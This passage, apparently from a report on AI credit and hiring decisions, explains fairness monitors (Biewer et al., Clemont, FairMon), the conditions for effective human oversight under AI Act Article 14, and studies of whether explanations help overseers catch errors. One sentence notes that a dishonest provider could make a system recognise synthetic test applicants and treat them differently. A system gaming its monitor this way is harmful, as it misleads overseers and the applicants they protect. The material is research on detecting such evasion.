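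## A monitor that checks each decision for unequal treatment

Even with a faithful explanation of the decorator's score, the clerk cannot tell whether the system would have scored a very similar applicant much better. A monitor can check this directly. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) adapted one from tests for manipulated software in diesel cars, for overseers who have to decide on a case while it is still open. The journal version is *Software doping analysis for human oversight* (2024). For each real applicant, the monitor generates similar ones, runs the system on them and compares the scores. It uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a black box.

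### Similar people, similar scores

The monitor checks individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Group fairness instead compares groups, for example by their approval rates. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness mathematically and showed that equal rates can hide blatant unfairness to individuals. For example, a bank could approve 60 per cent of applicants in each of two districts, but choose the safest borrowers in one and choose at random in the other.

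Their definition is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change:

d_Out(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L · d_In(i₁, i₂)

P is the system, and i₁ and i₂ are the data of two people. d_In measures how different the people are, d_Out measures how far apart their scores are, and L is a constant. If L is 10 and two people are 0.3 apart, their scores may differ by at most 3 points. The condition guarantees similar results for two groups only if the groups are similar as measured by d_In. If people in the decorator's district earn less on average, a system can satisfy the condition and still refuse them more often.

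Biewer and colleagues found three weaknesses in this condition. It allows only a linear limit, it covers inputs that don't matter, and no monitor can check it in practice.

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the linear limit with an invented hiring system that combines five marks into an overall score between 0 and 1. Two applicants differ only in their skill marks, 0.20 and 0.19, and score 0.53 and 0.50. They consider such a small step normal. The distance between the applicants is about 0.0045, so the constant L has to be at least 6.7 to permit the gap in their scores. In a second version of the system, applicants with skill marks of 0.20 and 0.13 score 0.67 and 0.49. That looks unfair, but the applicants are about 0.031 apart, so any L of at least 6.7 permits a gap of 0.21 or more, and the system passes.

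The condition also applies to every pair of inputs the system could accept, including impossible people such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of business accounts. Even when both people are plausible, unfair treatment of someone who never applies is at most a threat of harm. To check the decorator's score, a monitor might also have to compare her with every possible applicant. If the system uses 20 facts with ten possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants.

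### A limit that need not be a straight line

Biewer and colleagues replaced the constant L with a function f and called the result func-fairness. A system is func-fair for a set of actual inputs if, for every actual input i and any input i′ whatsoever,

d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

The two distance measures and f form the contract, the agreed statement of which people count as similar and how much their scores may differ. If f multiplies the distance by L, and every possible input counts as actual, the contract is the Lipschitz condition.

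For the hiring system, Biewer and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit f of 0.001 + 8d for distances d up to 0.01, 0.001 + 4d up to 0.1, and 0.001 + 2d beyond that. The small step now passes because its gap of 0.03 is below the limit of about 0.037. The large one fails because its gap of 0.18 exceeds the limit of about 0.126. But this f sometimes allows a bigger gap between people who are more similar. The limit is 0.081 for two people exactly 0.01 apart, but only about 0.041 for two people slightly further apart. The example shows how easily someone can write a contract with consequences they didn't intend.

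Func-fairness only partly solves the problem of irrelevant inputs, because the second person in each comparison can still be imaginary. If the monitor compared the decorator only with real applicants, it could detect unfair treatment only if the right person happened to have applied too. Biewer and colleagues therefore allow imaginary applicants, preferring some false alarms to missed cases. They expect a competent overseer to notice when an imaginary applicant is implausible and dismiss the alarm.

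### How the search works

The monitor cannot try every imaginary applicant, so it searches for the worst comparison it can find in the time available:

1. It starts with a synthetic applicant identical to the real one.
2. It proposes a changed version, for example with a slightly higher income.
3. It runs the system on this version and computes the fairness score F = f(d_In) − d_Out, which is the permitted gap minus the actual gap.
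4. If this is the lowest F so far, it stores the score and the synthetic applicant.
5. It decides whether to continue from the new version or go back to the previous one. If F has fallen, it always continues from the new version. If F has risen, it does so with probability e^(−β × rise), where β is a setting.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until a timeout, then returns the lowest F and the synthetic applicant who produced it, known as the witness.

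The randomness in step 5 keeps the search from getting stuck. If the monitor accepted only improvements, it would get stuck at any applicant for whom every small change raised F, even if a much worse comparison lay further away. With β at 0.5, it accepts a rise of 2 points in F about 37 per cent of the time.

The monitor then divides F by the permitted gap, so that overseers can compare cases. Suppose a system scores applicants out of 100, and gives a real applicant 45 and a synthetic one 65. The contract limits the gap between two people this similar to 5 points. F is 5 − 20 = −15, and the normalised score is −15 / 5 = −3, so the gap is four times the limit. In general, a normalised score of −n means a gap of n + 1 times the limit. A normalised score of 0 means the gap is at the limit, and 1 means there is no gap.

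The published algorithm minimises F and divides only at the end, which can make the normalised score misleading. Suppose the search also finds a second synthetic applicant, much more like the real one, with a limit of 1 point and a gap of 10. F is only −9, so the monitor keeps the first witness and reports −3, although the second gap is ten times its limit. The score can also be misleading when the result looks fair. The search starts with an exact copy of the applicant, for whom F is the gap the contract allows between identical people. If the contract allows 1 point, a synthetic applicant with a limit of 5 and a gap of 3 has a higher F of 2. The monitor may then report the copy's perfect normalised score of 1, when the other comparison would have given 0.4. Minimising the normalised score from the start would avoid both problems.

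The monitor also works only on systems that always give the same score for the same data, and many language models do not. The system must be fast too, because every proposal requires another run. In ten seconds, the monitor can make about 10,000 comparisons if the model answers in a millisecond, but only two if it takes five seconds.

### What a negative score proves

A negative score proves that the system has broken the contract. The overseer can re-enter the real and synthetic applicants, see both scores and check the subtraction. The monitor's output doesn't describe the system's reasons, so it can't be wrong about them as an explanation can.

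A positive score does not prove that the system treated the person fairly, because the monitor may have run out of time before it found a counterexample. Biewer and colleagues warn that overseers will trust the system too much if the monitor's display gives the impression that the treatment was fair. A dishonest provider could also adapt the attack on LIME and SHAP, so that the system recognises synthetic applicants and gives each one a score close to the real applicant's. This would be harder if the synthetic applicants looked like real people.

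### The overseer with 4,096 applicants

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor's use with an invented university that uses a system to score applicants for its doctoral programme in computer science. The system considers the position of the applicant's last university in an official ranking, their average grade and their result in a standardised test. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. Without help, she would have to check every application by hand.

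The monitor gives three of the 4,096 applicants a negative score:

- Alexa has a low score and would be out. Her synthetic counterpart would stay in, although he differs from her only in coming from the university one place below hers in the ranking. Unica looks into it and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at the other are not. She has found an unfair score and a possible case of racial discrimination.
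- John has an average score and would stay in, but his counterpart scores much lower. Unica reads his file, sees a notorious online university, an average grade of 1.8 and a test result of 13 per cent, and rejects him.
- Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that the system has overrated Eugene, but he would have stayed in anyway, so she changes nothing.

The monitor finds people whom the system treats too well as readily as those it treats too badly. It can't tell which is which, because a breach concerns the difference between two scores, and either could be wrong. In John's case, the counterpart's low score might have been the wrong one. Unica could find out only by judging John's file herself, and John, who would have passed without the monitor, was rejected as a result. He might reasonably ask why she examined his file so closely and not the files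 of other average candidates.

Alexa's case is unusually clear because it is hard to think of a good reason why a university one place lower in the ranking should earn an applicant a much higher score. If her counterpart had also had a better grade and a worse test result, Unica would have had to decide how much each difference should count, a judgement the contract was meant to contain.

Three alarms are few enough for one person to investigate. Biewer and colleagues propose that if there were hundreds, or if they formed a worrying pattern, Unica should make sure that nobody uses the system until someone has found the cause. The university might then abandon it or stop using it for certain groups.

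Biewer and colleagues call this illustration a toy example and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use, so three in 4,096 is not a detection rate. They planned studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor.

### Why a breach is not yet unlawful discrimination

Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason. The monitor checks only for the first kind, and it can't judge whether a difference is justified. If the bank's system scores the decorator worse than a synthetic applicant with slightly longer accounts, the bank may have good evidence that businesses often fail just before that point. In *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account centred on the overseer, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) therefore treat unfairness as a useful sign of discrimination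 but reject letting software rule out discrimination without a person. They add that the formula alone does not define fairness, because with badly chosen distances it would measure something else.

The law also does not forbid every unjustified difference in treatment. Biewer and colleagues explain that EU rules bind private parties only in certain areas, such as employment, and only for certain characteristics. The rules do not generally forbid discrimination by local origin or financial situation. So if the decorator's witness is another decorator with identical finances in a different district, the first decorator may have been treated unfairly but lawfully. The treatment could be unlawful if the district was a proxy for ethnic origin.

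Biewer and colleagues find this gap hard to defend for machines. The law lets private parties make even irrational choices out of respect for their autonomy, but a system that has merely learnt to discriminate has no autonomy to respect. They suggest considering a broad ban on discrimination by AI systems, with an exception for objectively justified differences. A bank's defence that it exercised its own autonomy in choosing the system is weak if it did not know about the pattern, and the monitor would make it harder for the bank to claim ignorance.

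A witness could also help someone who goes to court. People who claim discrimination normally have to prove the facts, which is very difficult when a complex algorithm is involved. The Court of Justice shifts the burden of proof to the other side if there is an initial case and the claimant would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the ban on discrimination. Biewer and colleagues think the monitor's results could supply that initial case. But the bank would hold those results, so the decorator would first have to obtain them.

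Someone can also be treated unfairly without any breach. The monitor covers only unfairness that the system itself introduces. If the bank has recorded the decorator's income with a zero missing, the monitor compares her with other people on that lower income and finds nothing wrong. It also finds nothing if the system scores her and everyone like her equally badly. A bank could detect some group patterns by storing the alarms and checking whether, for example, they concern women more often than men. Neither the scoring system nor the clerk would need to know anyone's sex.

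### Who writes the contract

The monitor's reports depend on the contract. Suppose the decorator's counterpart in another district has a much lower risk score. If the contract gives postcodes no weight, the two count as identical and almost any gap between their scores is a breach, but if it treats a change of district as a large difference, the same gap may be allowed. A bank that writes its own contract can therefore set the terms so that the monitor never reports a breach.

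Biewer and colleagues give no default values, because the right ones depend on the system, the data and the situation. But they say a contract should not single out particular people, because the monitor would then introduce unfairness itself. They argue that developers have a moral duty to find acceptable values, and that so do authorities, supervisory institutions and certifiers, who can enforce the choice. They think computer scientists cannot settle it alone. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still describes specifying a meaningful comparison as a recurring challenge.

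Dwork and colleagues suggested that software might learn the distances. Another approach is to ask people to judge cases instead of writing a formula. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) describes a way to train a system with feedback from any number of human auditors who report unfair treatment. The auditors don't have to define similarity, but someone still has to choose them and decide how many must object.

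The bank could propose a contract, since it knows what predicts repayment, but a supervisory authority should approve it before the first applicant arrives. This arrangement resembles the one for explanation software. Facts that must not affect the decision should have no weight in the distance between applicants. The authority could also test the contract on a few pairs of applicants whom everyone agrees the bank should treat alike. If the contract allows a large difference in treatment within a pair, it is too permissive.

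### Applicants who see their own witness

Biewer and colleagues also advise limiting access to the monitor's results, because applicants could use them to manipulate their scores. A witness with a better score shows an applicant which small change to the data would help. If the decorator learns that the score improves sharply once a business has 24 months of accounts, she may be tempted to report 24 months when she has only 22.

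However, such a witness closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice suggested. The search for a witness and the search for an explanation have different goals, but both may lead to the same 24 months. The risk of gaming is also greatest for facts that applicants report themselves. Alexa could not change her university, and someone who waits two months for real accounts is not cheating. A bank could therefore reasonably withhold the witness until it has verified the applicant's data, but it would have a weak justification for withholding it after a refusal.

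### Monitors that compare real decisions

In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) compared each decision only with earlier real ones, an approach that Biewer and colleagues had rejected. Their tool, Clemont, stores every decision. When a new one arrives, it finds all past applicants who are within a fixed distance of the new applicant but whose results differed by more than a fixed amount, and shows them to a human expert. Its contract consists of two distances and two thresholds, with no function f.

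Clemont finds every breach among the stored decisions, so an absence of alarms is stronger evidence of equal treatment than it is with a search that stops at a timeout. It also never runs the system on invented people, so there are no test cases that the system could be built to detect and handle differently. But it depends on luck, which Biewer and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it can only compare people who happen to apply. Clemont has no similar applicant to compare with the first self-employed decorator, for example. And when an alarm sounds, the person treated unfairly may be the earlier applicant, whose file the bank closed months ago.

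Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on three standard datasets about people, with two ordinary models for each. On 1,000 German loan records, it found breaches in 0.0 per cent of one model's decisions and 2.9 per cent of the other's. The figures were 0.1 and 23.2 per cent on about 49,000 American income records, and 1.8 and 55.4 per cent on about 6,200 records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The results show that two models of the same data can differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar people. However, the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, so they don't show that one model discriminated against more than half the defendants. Training models to be fair reduced the number of breaches but did not always eliminate them.

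The monitor ran fast enough that a clerk would not notice the delay. On a laptop, one search method took between 0.30 and 1.21 milliseconds per decision, and another took between 0.74 and 5.38. Comparing each applicant with all the earlier ones was even faster on data sets of this size. A bank could run both kinds of monitor, using Clemont for conflicts with past decisions and synthetic applicants for cases without a precedent.

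An audit can also summarise several comparisons in one number. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a general scheme that finds a person's nearest neighbours in the data, scores the treatment of each pair and combines the scores. If the decorator has ten neighbours and the system treats her like nine of them, averaging the scores will almost hide the tenth, whereas Biewer and colleagues' monitor would report only the tenth. If she is an unusual applicant, an audit that always takes the ten nearest people may also include some who are not very near.

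Most other run-time monitors check group fairness. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that continuously calculates rates for different groups and raises an alarm when they drift too far apart. The paper applies it to content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software made over 90 per cent of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80 per cent and approached 100 at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suspect a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages. A monitor of individual decisions would probably have missed this pattern, but German speakers cannot tell from the pattern whether the decision about their own content was wrong.

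*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes software "shields" that intervene while a system is in use to keep its decisions fair, whereas a monitor only reports the problem. A shield works without an attentive clerk, but a clerk can look up who attends Alexa's university or notice that John's test result was 13 per cent, and a shield cannot. Biewer and colleagues leave the decision to the overseer because there may be a good reason for a difference that the contract forbids.

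## What a human overseer needs in order to act on an explanation

An accurate explanation, or an alarm from a fairness monitor, helps the decorator only if the clerk acts on it. The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but it does not define the word. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed a definition based on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk.

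### Four conditions

A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and the person knows this, is able to take that action, and wants to. From this, Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions. An overseer is effective if and only if he or she has all of the following:

- Causal power: the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
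- Self-control: the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Suppose the decorator's income is missing a zero in the bank's files, and the clerk's panel correctly shows that low income accounts for most of her 9 per cent. Even with an explanation this good, the clerk may lack causal power. He spots the error and presses the override button, but it only attaches a comment to the file, and the refusal goes out overnight. Sterz and colleagues call such an override a pseudo-option. If the button worked but required an hour of paperwork, the override would be unattractive but still a real option.

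He lacks self-control if he reaches her file at the end of a long day and can no longer take in what the panel shows. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job too uneventful for any normal person to stay focused on. His intentions may also not fit the role. If the bank pays clerks by the number of files they close, he may notice the error and let it pass. Intentions can fail to fit the role even without bad faith, as when a personnel manager has to invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, and finds that the two duties conflict.

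The panel contributes directly only to epistemic access, and only in part. It shows the clerk that a low income figure raised the score, but he has to check the decorator's bank statements to learn that the figure is wrong. He also has to know what each of his options would do. Correcting the figure produces a new score, while overriding the recommendation may just send the file to a colleague who sees the same 9 per cent. If the panel had listed her postcode instead, he would have needed to know something about the town and discrimination law.

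Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. They link the system's understandability to only one of their four conditions, epistemic access. Training is the only factor they link to all four.

On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A clerk whose override button does nothing is therefore not responsible for failing to stop the refusal, even if his name is on the letter. A clerk who uses a working button to turn away people he dislikes is responsible, but his oversight is ineffective. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so the manager who decided to pay clerks by the file may share the blame for errors they let pass.

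The definition is somewhat circular because it requires "sufficient" knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient if it lets the overseer achieve the relevant aims. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions system require different knowledge and powers, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they don't measure how many faulty scores a bank's clerks miss.

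### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14, like Article 13, applies to credit scoring only from December 2027. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

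Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues matched these five things to their own conditions.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition | What an explanation of one score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Epistemic access | Little, since this takes knowledge of many scores |
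| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its outputs | Epistemic access, self-control | Nothing directly, and a persuasive one may increase reliance |
| (c) | Interpret its outputs correctly | Epistemic access | A good deal |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Causal power, self-control | A reason to do so, but no authority |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | Causal power, self-control | Very little |

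The list leaves out some things the clerk needs. It includes the system's output but not its input, where the missing zero is. It also omits intentions, though Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's penalties give people a reason to comply. Authority comes from Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

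Point (b) concerns automation bias, relying on a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It is most likely with systems that usually work well, because people have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for some time, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A clerk who has checked 200 scores against bank statements and found them all correct may well not check the next one.

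The Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not ensure that they check the system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that the Act uses "automation bias" to mean too much trust in AI. People can also trust AI too little, as Schemmer's participants did with the hotel reviews. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article names one psychological effect and leaves out others, such as hindsight bias and exhaustion.

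### Measuring how well an overseer detects faults

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a witness has seen a face before. Here the "signal" is a faulty output, and there are four possible results:

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts |
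|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs to which the overseer objects. The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves, and the overseer objects to everything above some level of suspicion. Two numbers describe the overseer's performance:

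d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). When d′ is 0, the overseer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the overseer wants before objecting. It is positive if the overseer is reluctant to object and negative if they are quick to object.

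Suppose the clerk checks 1,000 scores, 20 of which are faulty. His hit rate is 0.7 and his false-alarm rate is 0.2, so his sensitivity is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37, and his criterion is about 0.16. He catches 14 of the 20 faults but also objects to 196 of the 980 sound scores, so 14 of his 210 objections, or one in 15, are right.

If the bank measured his accuracy, he would look worse than a colleague who accepted every score unread, because he would be right about 798 scores and the colleague about 980. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often fail to separate the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to respond.

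Some measures change the clerk's willingness to object but not his sensitivity to faults. If his manager tells him to object whenever he has the slightest doubt, he may catch 18 faults, but he will raise about 457 false alarms. If he has to write a report after every override, he may object to only 94 scores and catch 10 faults. If training raised his sensitivity to 2, he could catch the same 14 faults as before with only about 69 false alarms.

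To raise the clerk's sensitivity, the bank has to give him better evidence or help him use it. It could show him the applicant's bank statements beside the figures that the system used, let him practise on known faults, or give him more time. A faithful explanation can also raise sensitivity if it points to something he can check. Bonuses, penalties and general warnings about automation bias probably affect mainly his willingness to object. Automation bias can lower both sensitivity and willingness, since a clerk who trusts the system needs more evidence before he objects and has less of it because he has stopped looking.

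The bank can also change which cases he sees. Suppose a fairness monitor or some other filter selects 100 of the 1,000 scores, including 16 of the 20 faulty ones. If the clerk's two rates stay the same, he objects to about 28 scores, of which about 11 are faulty. He wastes much less effort, but he never sees four of the faulty scores.

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees which scores are faulty. Agreement is easy when a zero is missing, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard before a score can be called unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the provider's interpretation of fairness binds the deployer's overseer. They argue that, in hiring, the overseer should instead consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. If the clerk objects because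 the decorator's district raised her score, the objection counts as a hit if the standard rules out using districts and as a false alarm otherwise.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Early results were discouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants accepted AI suggestions more readily when they came with explanations, but were no more accurate. This would be expected if explanations changed people's willingness to object without improving their ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Newer experiments have therefore also varied how the system presents its advice.

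In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the legal provision each post broke. A third of them had no AI help. Another third saw one recommended provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no recommendation. Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

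When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a recommendation and rationale. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0 and 86.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with a recommendation and rationale. Wrong advice misled people most when it was close to the right answer.

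This is good evidence that the form of an explanation affects how many errors people catch, but it doesn't mean the bank should adopt the two-sided form. At face value, the percentages imply that this form gives more correct decisions overall only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. With 20 faults in 1,000 scores, the clerk would catch more faults but might make more mistakes on sound scores. The experiment also added opposing arguments and removed the recommendation at the same time, so it can't show which change helped. Neither kind of AI help reliably improved the reasons participants wrote for their reports, and a clerk has to give the applicant reasons too.

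An AI's recommendation seems to affect people's judgement, with or without an explanation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in Britain judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without help, and others had one of several kinds of help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The type of help had no significant overall effect on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell whether the theme was present. Compared with having no AI, a bare recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, meaning that people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with them, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.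 People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion.

Benk and Miller call the shift toward saying yes a hidden bias, but it may also have been an improvement. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was about 1.16, so a fall of 0.34 moved people closer to neutral. The experiment shows that explanations can make people more willing to say yes. It doesn't directly show that overseers miss more faults, because participants were looking for a theme among words, not for mistakes by the AI.

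Daish and colleagues tested explanations of an AI system's fairness. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS records. The researchers had altered the records so that criminal history no longer depended on sex or ethnicity. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations alone and 11.1 with the charts added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent.

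These gaps may be largely due to chance, because gaps tend to be larger when people make fewer decisions. An unbiased participant who was right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points after 8, 16 and 32 decisions, close to the published figures. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem of this kind, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The recommendations were also balanced across groups, so the experiment could not test whether people would catch a biased system. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and people found the version with charts harder to use.

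Another experiment was closer to the decorator's situation. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow one as the other, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission unit. This is not very surprising, since each piece of biased advice may look reasonable on its own.

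HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar problem in an experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five job candidates for interview, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants could not have identified a wrong recommendation by checking the qualifications more closely.

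Making people form their own opinion before they see the output may help. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this partly counteracted the influence of the AI's answer, though people liked the system less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent judgements from the person and the AI, so that the person never has to accept or reject advice. Either approach could help the clerk resist a persuasive panel, but it would not help with the missing zero if he and the system used the same wrong income figure.

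### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents in 2021 and argued that there is little evidence people can do what oversight rules expect of them. Such rules may also make flawed systems look legitimate. A public authority could introduce a biased system, present an official's review of its outputs as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues, who discuss the criticism, add that organisations often adopt AI because it is meant to outperform people, and then expect the same people to correct it. Green wants institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

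Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that people do sometimes catch errors. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at an American child welfare hotline were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Sterz and colleagues also think critics should not dismiss oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective.

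Another reply is that critics expect too much of one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. At the bank, the clerk could correct individual scores, engineers could look for patterns across thousands of them and retrain the system, and a compliance officer could enforce the law. This would help with the problem in the lending experiment, because the engineers could detect discrimination that isn't visible in any single file, although they would probably find it too late to help the decorator.

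Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly requires a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By these definitions, a bank cannot call its oversight effective just because a clerk signs every refusal. Accepting these definitions means accepting much of Green's argument, since the bank would then need evidence that the clerk makes a difference. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

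Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that require an overseer without requiring results. Article 14 is better because it requires oversight to be effective, but it sets no minimum number of faults that an overseer must catch. Unless the standards for testing compliance set one, a provider could give the clerk a panel, a stop button and a training course, and still leave him unable to recognise a bad score.

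### The overseer's job

Overseers also have to stay attentive for months. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues invited 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience to four workshops. Participants first had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds for each.

Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. They then considered checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, those that decided whether a student passed, or those that were most fun to read. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded, because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another tried to catch AI errors that would make a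 student fail, reasoning that too many points do no harm, and found this more satisfying. A student's mark could therefore have depended on who checked it.

Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. One suggested that knowing more about the system would have made it easier to switch from grading to overseeing. An explanation may therefore help people understand their own job as well as the output. Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a model of good work from organisational psychology to produce 12 points for designers to consider.

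Participants sketched interfaces that grouped similar answers, showed how certain the AI was and reminded people to take breaks. One group wanted a page for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student had answered well. Faas and colleagues caution that people's relationship with the AI might affect how well they oversee it. The study did not measure how many grading errors participants caught, so the workshops show why people disengage from oversight but not which interface would prevent it.

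Two groups left out a button for accepting each grade because they thought it would draw people back into grading everything. This is a sensible idea, but at a bank it would mean that no person decides the cases the clerk doesn't look at, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any refusals among them. If the clerk looks only at doubtful scores, the bank might therefore prefer that he also press "accept" on the rest, 60 times a day, although after the SCHUFA judgment a routine click is unlikely to keep those refusals outside Article 22.

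## Records that make later inspection possible

If the clerk presses "accept" 60 times a day, he will not remember fourteen months later whether he weighed the decorator's case or just pressed the button. The auditor can find out only from a record, meaning data the bank stored while the system was running so that someone could later reconstruct the decision.

### The record of one refused loan

Suppose the clerk refused the loan on Tuesday 14 October 2025. A full record might contain these invented entries:

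| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Loan of €15,000; income of €3,000 a month, typed in from her tax return; one year of accounts; two missed payments, from the credit agency's file at 10:41; postcode | Did the bank have its facts right? |
| Model and software version | Credit model 4.2 and data conversion software 1.9, with a digital fingerprint of each file | Did the system she faced have a fault that a later version lacks? |
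| Settings and random seed | Limit of 6 per cent; explanation method and its reference applicant; seed 731 | Which limit applied, and can anyone reproduce the explanation? |
| Output | Risk of 9.0 per cent; recommendation to refuse | Did the clerk follow the system or depart from it? |
| Explanation shown | The panel's exact text and layout, with "short trading history" and "missed payments" at the top | Could the clerk have noticed a problem? |
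| What the overseer did | Clerk 17 opened the panel but no documents, and accepted; the override button was active | Did a person really decide, and who is responsible? |
| Timestamps | Score at 10:44:07, panel at 10:44:09, acceptance at 10:44:21, letter at 16:30 | Did the clerk see the explanation before he decided, and for how long? |

The record has to contain a copy of the input. If it only links to the customer's file and the bank later corrects her income, the auditor will see a figure that never went into the score. The bank should also keep a copy of the data after the software has converted them. A zero can go missing when the clerk types the income or when the software converts it, and an auditor needs both copies to tell which happened.

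Storing the output lets the auditor check the first three fields by recomputing the output from them. If the rerun gives 7 per cent instead of the recorded 9, something in the record is wrong or missing.

An experienced clerk can read two factors in twelve seconds, so the time between the panel and the acceptance does not prove that the clerk was careless. An auditor could learn more from thousands of such records, including how often clerks depart from the recommendation. After the SCHUFA judgment, that rate may be the bank's best evidence that people make its decisions.

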